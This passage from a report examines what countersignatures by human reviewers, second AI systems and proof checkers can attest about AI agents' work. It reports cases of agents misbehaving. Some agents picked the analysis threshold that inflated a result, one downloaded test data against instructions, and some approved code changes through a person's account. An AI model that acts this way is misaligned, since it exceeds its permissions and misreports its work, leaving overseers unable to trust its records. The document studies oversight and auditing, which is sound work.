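A simpler approach is for each party to keep its own log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) proposed this to the body that develops internet standards in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft that expired in November. The user, the agent and the service would each record their own part, and a shared identifier would link the entries. The service would log the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it.

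An owner can already check part of an agent's work against records the agent did not write, without any new protocol. Suppliers send order confirmations, banks issue statements, and email servers log messages, as AOL's did in *Selner*. These records rarely share an identifier with the agent's own, so someone has to match them by hand.

### Who controls the witness

The options differ mainly in who could falsify the second account.

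| Who controls the witness | Example | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | A seal on its own record, or receipts like Basu's | Later edits, or tool calls that the model invented | Anything the harness itself left out or made up |
| The operator, outside the harness | The ledger of Dai and colleagues, or a mail gateway | False or missing entries in the harness's record | Actions that bypass the recorder, or changes by the operator to both accounts |
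| The model provider | Stored copies of model calls | Changes to the ledger's account of those calls | What the tools did, and calls that the provider did not store |
| The service that the agent called | Figuera's receipts, or a supplier's order log | False or missing entries about that service | Local work, and false receipts from a dishonest service |
| A reader with only the record | A colleague or another model | Contradictions within the record | A false record that is consistent |

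How independent the witness must be depends on whom the person relying on the signature has reason to doubt. A laboratory that runs its own agent mostly needs to catch mistakes by the model and the harness, and a ledger run by the laboratory's own IT staff can do that. Patent tribunals likewise accepted an inventor's co-workers as witnesses if their knowledge did not come from the inventor.

A customer who buys an agent's work from a vendor is in a weaker position, because the vendor may control the harness and the ledger. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that lets customers export signed ledger entries and verify them with an independent tool. But the operator's infrastructure signs the entries, so verification confirms only that they match what the operator recorded. The developers also admit that exports once suggested the record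 was complete when the system could not tell whether anything was missing, a fault they have since fixed. A customer with a lot at stake should ask for at least one account that the vendor does not hold, such as the provider's copies or a log from a service that the agent used.

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. For an agent that sends emails, orders supplies and edits data, the second writers could be a mail gateway, the supplier's order log and a file server that keeps old versions. A company that does this will soon find out which actions have no second writer. It can then route those actions through something the agent does not control, or have the witness leave them out of the signed statement.

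Recording more also reduces privacy, because a ledger of all model traffic contains every confidential document that the agent read. Zhao would keep only the fields needed to check the claim, and would limit who can see them. For an email, the recipient and the attachment's hash may be enough. But no one could use those fields to detect a changed sentence in the email's body, so the owner has to decide which alterations matter before choosing what to keep.

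### Accurate records of mistaken work

A second writer attests only that something happened, which doesn't establish that the work was correct. A perfect ledger of the failed database repair would have confirmed only that the agent edited the files. A supplier's receipt can show that the agent ordered 5 grams of a reagent, even if the experiment needed a different one. An x402 seller's software signs automatically after any successful paid response, whether or not the data in the response is correct.

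A second writer's record is rarely enough to judge the work, because it covers only a small part of what the agent did. The mail gateway has no record of why the agent sent an email, and the file server has no record of whether plot 88 belonged in the analysis. A colleague who understands the trial can judge both, but often has no independent knowledge of what the agent did.

The owner can combine the two. The colleague first compares the agent's record with the gateway's log and the file server's versions, then assesses the work that those outside records confirm. Her statement should name the outside records she used and who controlled them. If the exclusion of plot 88 appears only in the agent's report, she can say whether the stated reason is a good one, but she should add that the report is her only evidence for the exclusion.

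## What a human reviewer's countersignature can attest

A competent person who reads an agent's record may know things that aren't in it. An agronomist may remember that plot 88 lies in a hollow where water collects, or an engineer may know that a certain test sometimes passes by luck. The reviewer can also explain later what they looked at and why it satisfied them. But people who sign off others' work miss a lot, and studies of journal reviewers, nurses and programmers give some idea of how much.

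### Errors that journal reviewers miss

Researchers have tested peer review by inserting errors into papers and counting how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analyzed a trial at the medical journal BMJ that randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training workshop, a training package to work through alone, or no training. They had described the training in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004).

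*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarizes trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The journal reviewers were experts reading in their own field, and they missed most of the inserted errors. The volunteers who read agents' records for Dai and colleagues did about as badly, missing nearly two-thirds of the altered records. A witness with a narrower task might do better than a journal reviewer, who has to judge a whole paper and has little reason to search for a third fatal flaw after finding two.

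### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to sign for certain medicines, and the second signature is much like a countersignature. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the details without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed some kind of double-check on more than 93% of those, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were compatible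 with effects ranging from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

Nurses chose to check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. That may be because nurses who choose to check take the check more seriously. They may also have had more time or been more careful to begin with, and an observational study cannot separate these explanations.

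A primed check can miss an error even when it covers the step that contains the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the nurses did their double-check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

Other studies are more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that, in a simulation, two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. A table from the patient-safety organization ECRI includes a study in which independent checks caught 95% of errors, regardless of workload or time on shift. It also includes a simulation in which the second nurse had to notice that a medicine was for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general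 checklist and 80% with a checklist that included verifying the patient's identifiers.

2 Minute Medicine describes a trial in which pairs of emergency physicians systematically cross-checked each other's cases. Adverse events fell, mainly because there were fewer near misses.

The evidence is too mixed to give a general figure for how much a second person adds. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only thirteen studies, and their quality varied considerably. But the better results came from people who had a specific thing to check or did their own thinking, and a rule requiring two signatures does not ensure either condition.

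### How people approve agents' requests

Coding agents often need a user's approval before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not accept everything.

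To see whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Low stakes could explain why the testers caught so few commands overall, but not why they caught fewer later.

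People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants in the human-approval group still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). The two experiments used different requests, so it is hard to say why the results differ so much.

A reviewer's signature on finished code should not count as approval of the commands the agent ran to produce it, because people who review the code carefully do not always review the agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so telling people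 about such incidents may not make them more careful.

People also approve more of agents' code as they gain experience reviewing it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025 on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same period, their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for code that people submitted to the same projects went down.

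Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers became less attentive, and cite the drop in comments as evidence. But they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. Their data also cannot show how long anyone spent reviewing. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time may have passed before the reviewer opened the code.

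Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, looks more closely at one company, the London startup Bashi AI. On October 14, an engineer at Bashi approved eight linked changes in ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. A company engineer said that review agents draft such reviews and that a person checks their findings before posting. The record does not show how thorough those checks were.

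Sometimes the record did not show whether a person had made the decision. In the first half of October, 263 changes reached the main version of Bashi AI's software. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions and an agent had made the others, but nobody recorded which. Manji now recommends that only people hold the credentials for approving changes, and that a team define what a person's approval means.

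### Sound methods with opposite results

A witness can examine an analysis carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know whether its conclusion is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied four questions from politics, health, psychology and biology. For each question, they gave agents the same data and told them all to analyze it rigorously. The instructions differed only in a short paragraph that assigned each agent one of two beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens public support for the welfare state or that it weakens it. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. With 20 agents for each belief, the study produced 160 reports.

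The agents tended to find what they had been told to believe. Those with a favorable view of immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, and those with an unfavorable view tended to report the opposite. A smaller gap remained even after the team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

The team then chose 40 analyses at random and gave each analysis to three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field. The reviewers did not know that agents had done the work. They judged whether each analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), including analyses from both sides of each question. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the full set.

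The reviewers may well have been right to pass them. A researcher can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive over a period, and both are defensible. The first measure tended to produce negative results and the second positive ones. The agents also reacted differently to the same early finding, and either reaction would look reasonable in a report. When a simple model suggested that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an agent with an unfavorable view of immigration accepted the result. An agent with a favorable view suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and adjusted for them.

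The reviewers saw only a summary of the reported model, about as detailed as a typical publication. They could truthfully sign that its method had no major error, but not that the result was correct or even that it resembled the agent's other 99 results, which they never saw.

A witness who has the full record can count the models and compare their results. Miao and colleagues also propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is. To calculate it, they collect many analyses of the same data that have passed a review for major errors. They find the share with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. One human research team had reported a strong negative effect of immigration, and its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 3% of the acceptable analyses gave a result that extreme.

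A low m-value does not prove a result is wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the best one. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents happened to produce. But generating the 4,392 acceptable analyses for the immigration question cost only about $100, so a witness who doubts a result could afford to compare it with the alternatives.

### Why reading becomes superficial

The simplest reason a countersignature may not attest to a review is that there is too much to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of agents work on scientific problems for a few weeks, which produced material for 45 possible papers and eight experimental programs. They estimated that one person, spending three working days on each, would need more than seven months to review it all. They point out that when a result took months to produce, nobody could sign more work than they understood. Now a person can,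 and "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review".

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on agents' logs and other records because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of permission requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

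People also rely on work that was correct before. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse explained why she did not repeat the whole check for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right about most doses. The same habit is riskier with an agent, because its operator may have switched to a new model since Wednesday or given it a task it has not done before.

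When several people sign, each may expect another to find the errors. In simulations, some inexperienced nurses caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check after them than when they worked alone. A second signature can also become a formality. The nurses observed for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* treated it mainly as a requirement, partly because they lacked the staff and time for a real check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a completed form does not show that anyone made an independent check.

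A well-written report also explains each step it mentions before the reader has thought about what the step should have been, much as a colleague in a primed check announces the dose before the other person checks it. The reader then tends to ask whether the explanation is plausible. A typical coding agent's report mentions only about one action in eleven, so a reader who never opens the underlying record cannot ask about the rest.

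### How to examine a record

Suppose an agent tests a new additive in 48 battery cells and reports that the treated cells last 31% longer. A battery engineer has to decide whether to countersign the report.

The reviewer and the person requesting her signature should first agree on what she will examine and how long she will have. The instructions need to be specific, as the checklist for wrong-patient errors was. "Confirm that the results for all 48 cells appear in the test machine's own files" is more useful than "check the data".

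Before opening the agent's report, the reviewer should read only the question and the test plan, and write down what she expects. She would count a battery cell's life as over when its capacity falls to 80% of the original, a common convention. Based on earlier additives, she expects an improvement of 5% to 15%. If she read the agent's answer first, she might find reasons to accept it. The evidence for this step is indirect because it comes mostly from studies of nurses, not of people reading agents' records.

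The reported 31% is well outside her range, so she starts there and traces the figure back through the analysis script to the test machine's files. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent measured each cell's life until its capacity fell to 70%. The record shows that the agent had also tried 80% and 75%, and reported the limit that gave the largest difference. At 80%, the treated cells lasted 560 charging cycles and the others 500, an improvement of 12%. Someone who had checked only the arithmetic could have signed the report without knowing this.

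The reviewer should trace the claims that matter most, and then some others chosen at random, because errors may be where she would not think to look. If four of a report's 40 claims are wrong, checking five at random gives her a 43% chance of finding at least one error, and checking ten gives her a 70% chance, assuming she recognizes any error she checks. Even if all ten are correct, that is fairly weak evidence that the other 30 are.

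She should then repeat some of the work, using inputs that the agent could not have changed. She can recalculate the life of six cells from the test machine's files, but she cannot repeat a test that took four months. At Bashi AI, both engineers said their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the official check had passed. Both said reviews added little when they only read the changes or confirmed what the automated checks had already shown. These are two people's opinions, but they fit the hospital evidence.

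The engineer's statement should list what she did not examine, such as the other 42 cells and how the agent mixed the additive, so that the next reviewer can start there. It should also give the results for all three capacity limits, because a reader who sees only the 31% would be misled.

Finally, the battery engineer must be free to refuse, and signing with a condition is a poor substitute for refusing. One of the Bashi AI engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", which was to fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged before anyone had met the condition. The battery engineer should withhold her signature until the report includes the 12% figure. Her manager should not blame her for the delay, or the next witness will be more inclined to sign.

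This examination could easily take a day. Even the nurses' double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An organization without time to examine every run this way should examine the runs whose results people will rely on most. For the others, the witness can sign a weaker statement, such as that they have read the final report.

### The case for a plain signature

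A dated signature takes a few seconds and can be worth having even if the witness examined very little. Patent cases such as *Hahn v. Wong* are the best evidence that a signature can help establish a date. It helps most if the witness can later swear to when they signed.

A signature also names someone others can question. In *Berry v. Webb*, the laboratory partner who had signed the notebook could testify about experiments he had watched. A witness who had only read the record could still say which parts they had read and whether anything had seemed odd. This works only if investigators can find the person and that person made the decision to sign. An investigator who asked Manji about one of the 71 approvals might have learned only that Manji did not know who had made the decision.

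People may also do more careful work if they know a colleague will sign it. A researcher might write a clearer notebook page, and someone who sets up an agent might give it better instructions and save the files a witness will need. The patent panel in *Jex v. Wiese* expected corroboration to discourage fabrication but did not measure whether it did. People could also become less careful if they relied on the witness to catch their mistakes.

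Voluntary double-checks in the hospital data were associated with fewer errors, but the data do not show whether the first nurse was more careful or the second caught the mistakes. An organization could test whether expecting a countersignature makes its own staff more careful. It would choose half of its agents' runs at random for countersigning, tell the people responsible before they set up those runs, and compare the errors in the two halves before any witness reviewed the work.

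## What a second AI system's countersignature can attest

A person who examines an agent's record carefully can easily spend a day on one run. An AI model can read the same material in minutes, so a company has an obvious reason to use a second AI system as the witness. But "a second AI system checked this" can describe three very different checks:

- A model read the final report.
- A model searched the full record, and perhaps ran some of the steps again.
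- A fixed checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, applied a set of rules that does not change from run to run.

### Models that read only the report

Researchers test AI reviewers as they test human ones, by planting errors in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, along with two commercial review tools, reviewed the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Human journal reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors in the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, but those trials used different papers and errors, so the comparison is rough.

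Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, so the final set included deletions as well as altered text. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked whether they had measured other things and reported only what worked.

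This weakness is more serious for agents' reports than for journal papers, because agents' reports leave out most of what the agent did. A model given only the report can detect that two numbers in it disagree, but is unlikely to detect an analysis that the agent ran and didn't report.

Using many systems also creates more work for the person who reviews their comments. The eleven systems that Litvak compared made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, so a person using all eleven would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, and did not check all 100 planted errors by hand.

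Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve systems. These included their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, opens cited papers, and checks calculations with code. Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, working alone from detailed instructions, caught 61.3% and 81.1%.

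Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the machine-learning errors when the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and 49% when a 471-word prompt named four kinds of error to look for. But in astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the models' definite criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false with the longer prompt, compared with 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt. A statement that "Gemini reviewed the report" therefore means little unless it includes the prompt.

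For most of the twelve systems, fewer than 10% of criticisms of an unaltered paper were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of criticisms of the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics checker classified these criticisms as true or false, so its mistakes could have affected the percentages.

Results on citation errors suggest that a witness needs the source documents when it doesn't already know the material. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the errors in how authors described other papers, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature well. An agent's unpublished data is new to every model, so a witness to an agent's work is more like the astrophysics reviewers and needs the files behind the report.

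### Models that search the record

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much the record helps. DiscoveryAgent is a system in which AI agents analyze data in rounds, and a scientist can choose the hypothesis for each round. It saves every request and result, along with the version of the code the agents were using at the time. A separate model, which the team calls an audit agent, can then search these records.

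The team took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars that vary in brightness. They made 25 of the claims false, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. Some changes inflated a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation the agent had never done. The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

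With access to the record, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines precision, which is the share of flagged claims that really were false, with recall, which is the share of false claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 score requires both high precision and high recall. An auditor that flagged 25 claims, was right about 24 of them, and missed one that it should have flagged would have a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.96.

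When the same auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very few. Flagging just four, all correctly, would have scored 0.28. The auditor may have been sensibly cautious, because an altered number often looks as plausible as the original, and the scoring counted "uncertain" as a miss.

These results are strong evidence that a model can check whether a report agrees with a well-organized record. They do not show that the record is true, and model readers in *Hearsay* missed many false records. The auditor could only read and could not rerun anything, so its score does not measure re-performance.

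Half of the claims in this experiment were false, which is far more than in most real reports. An auditor that wrongly flags one in every 25 true claims would raise one false alarm for every 25 planted errors in the experiment. In a report with 50 claims and only one error, it would raise about two false alarms, which a person would have to check.

The organization of the record also seemed to matter. The team ran the same test on reports from two other systems, a research agent called Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, and auditors did worse with both. In one claim in the Kosmos report, the team raised the share of stars with data in a certain color band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Three of the six auditors missed the change, because the true figure was in a separate file that the data summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the team deleted a warning that the agent had used the same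 data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

The three systems made different claims, so some of the gap could come from harder errors. The team had other models rate the difficulty of each error afterwards, and DiscoveryAgent's record still gave better results at the same difficulty. However, the system's own developers designed the test. Even so, a laboratory that wants a machine witness should save each result with the request and code that produced it, since this takes little effort and also helps human witnesses.

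### People working with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They wrote a research paper about a DiscoveryAgent run on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and planted 36 errors in it. They selected these from 75 errors proposed by language models, after removing duplicates, easy ones, and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time available.

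Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent that could search it.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person, on average | 0.25 | 3.5 |

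The difference is large, but each group had only four people, so one unusually good or bad reviewer could have changed it considerably. The study also can't separate the effect of the record from that of AI help, because one group had both, while the group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use any AI tools. No group had AI help without the record, and the audit agent never worked without a person.

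Even with an audit agent, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors. They also reported 19 other problems, which might have been real flaws or false alarms. The team counted only matches with the planted errors, so it is unclear which they were. An hour with an audit agent is much better than an hour without one, but it does not justify signing that a paper has no serious errors.

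The sessions also show why a person should question the auditor's findings. In one, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent then distinguished the two quantities and withdrew its objection. This time the person seems to have been right. But an auditor that withdraws an objection when challenged might also withdraw a correct one, so the audit record should include the original objection and the reason for withdrawing it.

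### Running the steps again

In three case studies, the team let audit agents run code. The agents could read the original record but not change it, and they saved new work in a separate folder. This is a good arrangement for any machine witness because nobody can later confuse its results with those of the agent it is checking.

In one case, DiscoveryAgent studied "relay genes", which many other genes influence and which influence many others in turn. It reported that genes linked to autoimmune disease were more common among them, with an odds ratio of 2.91. When the team used audit agents to repeat the analysis with a fixed list of disease genes, the association held, but the odds ratio fell to 2.44.

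DiscoveryAgent had also reported that relay genes were especially likely to be suitable drug targets. The repeated analysis accounted for some genes having more database entries because scientists have studied them much more. The association then mostly weakened, and it held up only for small-molecule drugs. The problem was in the choice of analysis, so a model that had only compared the report with the record could have truthfully signed that they agreed, because DiscoveryAgent had done the analysis it described.

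Audit agents also found problems by reading. One traced a set of suspiciously useful predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded from the internet against instructions. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, so the team could return to the end of the previous round and continue under stricter controls. Another audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which makes no biological sense.

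Scientists directed much of this work and chose what to question. The cases show that a model with the right access can find serious problems, but the team did not measure how many it would miss.

### Why several models may count as only two

When one company's model approves work done by another company's model, the approval is less independent than it looks if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

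In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models are always wrong on the same items.

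A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the number is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas we would expect nine independent judges to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

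Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included some on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the nine judges were also worth only about two votes in a different task, choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The models in Kohli's panel are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer ones and found that the problem had not gone away. Their models also chose the better of two responses. These are the results for 400 pairs that all the models judged:

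| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

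The three most accurate models came from three different companies, yet together they were equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as the three Gemini models did. A leading model and a small open-weight model shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07.

Litvak's results seem to contradict this, because pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, with no penalty for false alarms, whereas in a vote, a single model that is right loses to a majority that is wrong. Reviewers of a long paper also have many places to look, so they can notice different problems even if they would make similar mistakes about any one of them. Several models are therefore more useful for listing possible errors than for confirming that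 there are none.

### Choosing a more independent second system

A second AI system from a different company may still not be independent of the first. Running the same model again is an even weaker check. When Litvak ran the models three times on the same papers, the repeat runs found no additional errors.

A difference in method may help more. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which astrophysics errors each reviewer caught. Skepthical and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same detailed instructions but worked differently. Skepthical did best on citations, where it had to open the sources, and Claude Code did best on numbers, where it wrote its own scripts. For these two kinds of error, whether one system caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If the first agent analyzed a spreadsheet by writing a script, the second could write its own from the original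 data without seeing the first. It would be less likely to repeat a coding mistake, although it could still make the same wrong assumption about the data.

A small open-weight model can also be useful, but mainly as a source of questions. Its errors are different partly because it makes many more of them. The three best models voting alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel of eleven on the 400 pairs, but slightly less accurate on a second, harder set of 300. It would be a mistake to let a weak model overrule a strong one simply because the weak model is more independent.

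Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap in errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Suppose a company has 100 claims from old projects and knows which are true. The model that does the work is wrong about ten of them, and the proposed witness is also wrong about ten. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about one claim on average, and the witness would catch nine of the first model's ten errors. If they are both wrong about six, the witness would catch only four. In that case, the company should look for another witness, even if this one scores well on public benchmarks.

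The examples must resemble the work that the witness will check, because two models may share few errors about spreadsheets but many about chemistry. A result based on only ten errors is rough, but it is more informative than the names of the companies that made the models.

### Checking claims and judging merit

GPT-5.6-Sol did very well at comparing DiscoveryAgent's claims with the record, but no better than chance at judging which of two research proposals was better.

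That second result comes from *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For each pair, a model has to choose the proposal that the researchers preferred.

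The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments on 60% of the pairs. The team estimated that another researcher would match them on 77%. Most of the other models scored close to 50%, the score for guessing, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

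The researchers' preferences are not a perfect standard either. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement with one another was only 53%, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which was better. In a comment about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models also used little effort and had no web search. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time.

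A machine's countersignature should cover claims that can be checked against the record, such as a claim that a sample contained 48 cells. The model can cite the relevant passage, and a person can check it. Whether the experiment was worth doing or its result is important can't be looked up in the record, so a person should decide that. The model may still offer an opinion, as long as nobody counts it as approval.

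### What a proof checker establishes

A fixed checker avoids many of these problems because it doesn't interpret its input. The strictest example is a proof checker for mathematics. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a core program called the kernel checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that if the proof passes, nobody needs to read it to know that the theorem follows. This guarantee is much stronger than any reader could give, and it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

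In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts a Lean proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof established that a pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked every step, but the committee withheld the proof while it reviewed the result.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that in early November the committee was comparing the definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee was also checking that the Lean version matched the written argument. Lean can establish that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a definition labeled "Yang–Mills theory" describes what physicists mean by the term.

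The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research behind the construction, a problem that a proof checker cannot detect.

A correct proof can establish too little. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list would satisfy that theorem. The theorem also has to state that the output contains the same names as the input. The proof checker will accept a valid proof of either theorem, so a person has to notice that only the second describes sorting.

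A person should also check what the proof assumes. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. If an agent added its own axiom, the theorem might follow from it almost immediately.

Test suites are weaker than proofs because they try only particular cases. As with proofs, it also matters what the tests check. A test of the battery analysis in the previous section might confirm that the script correctly counts the charging cycles until a cell reaches a given capacity. The script would pass whether the agent had set that capacity at 80% or, as it did, at 70%. A witness who relies on a test suite should state who wrote the tests and whether the agent could change them.

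Many systems combine a model with a fixed checker. In Skepthical, a model finds numerical claims and turns them into short programs, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the model selects which claims to check. Most of the errors that the numerical checker missed were in statements the model had not selected. The countersignature should therefore list the claims that the checker tested, so that nobody assumes it tested them all.

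A fixed checker's result supports only the statement that a named version of the software accepted a particular file under particular rules. Someone who knows the subject can then sign a second statement, that the theorem or the tests correspond to what the report claims. The second statement was the difficult one in the Yang–Mills case.

### Who answers for a machine's signature

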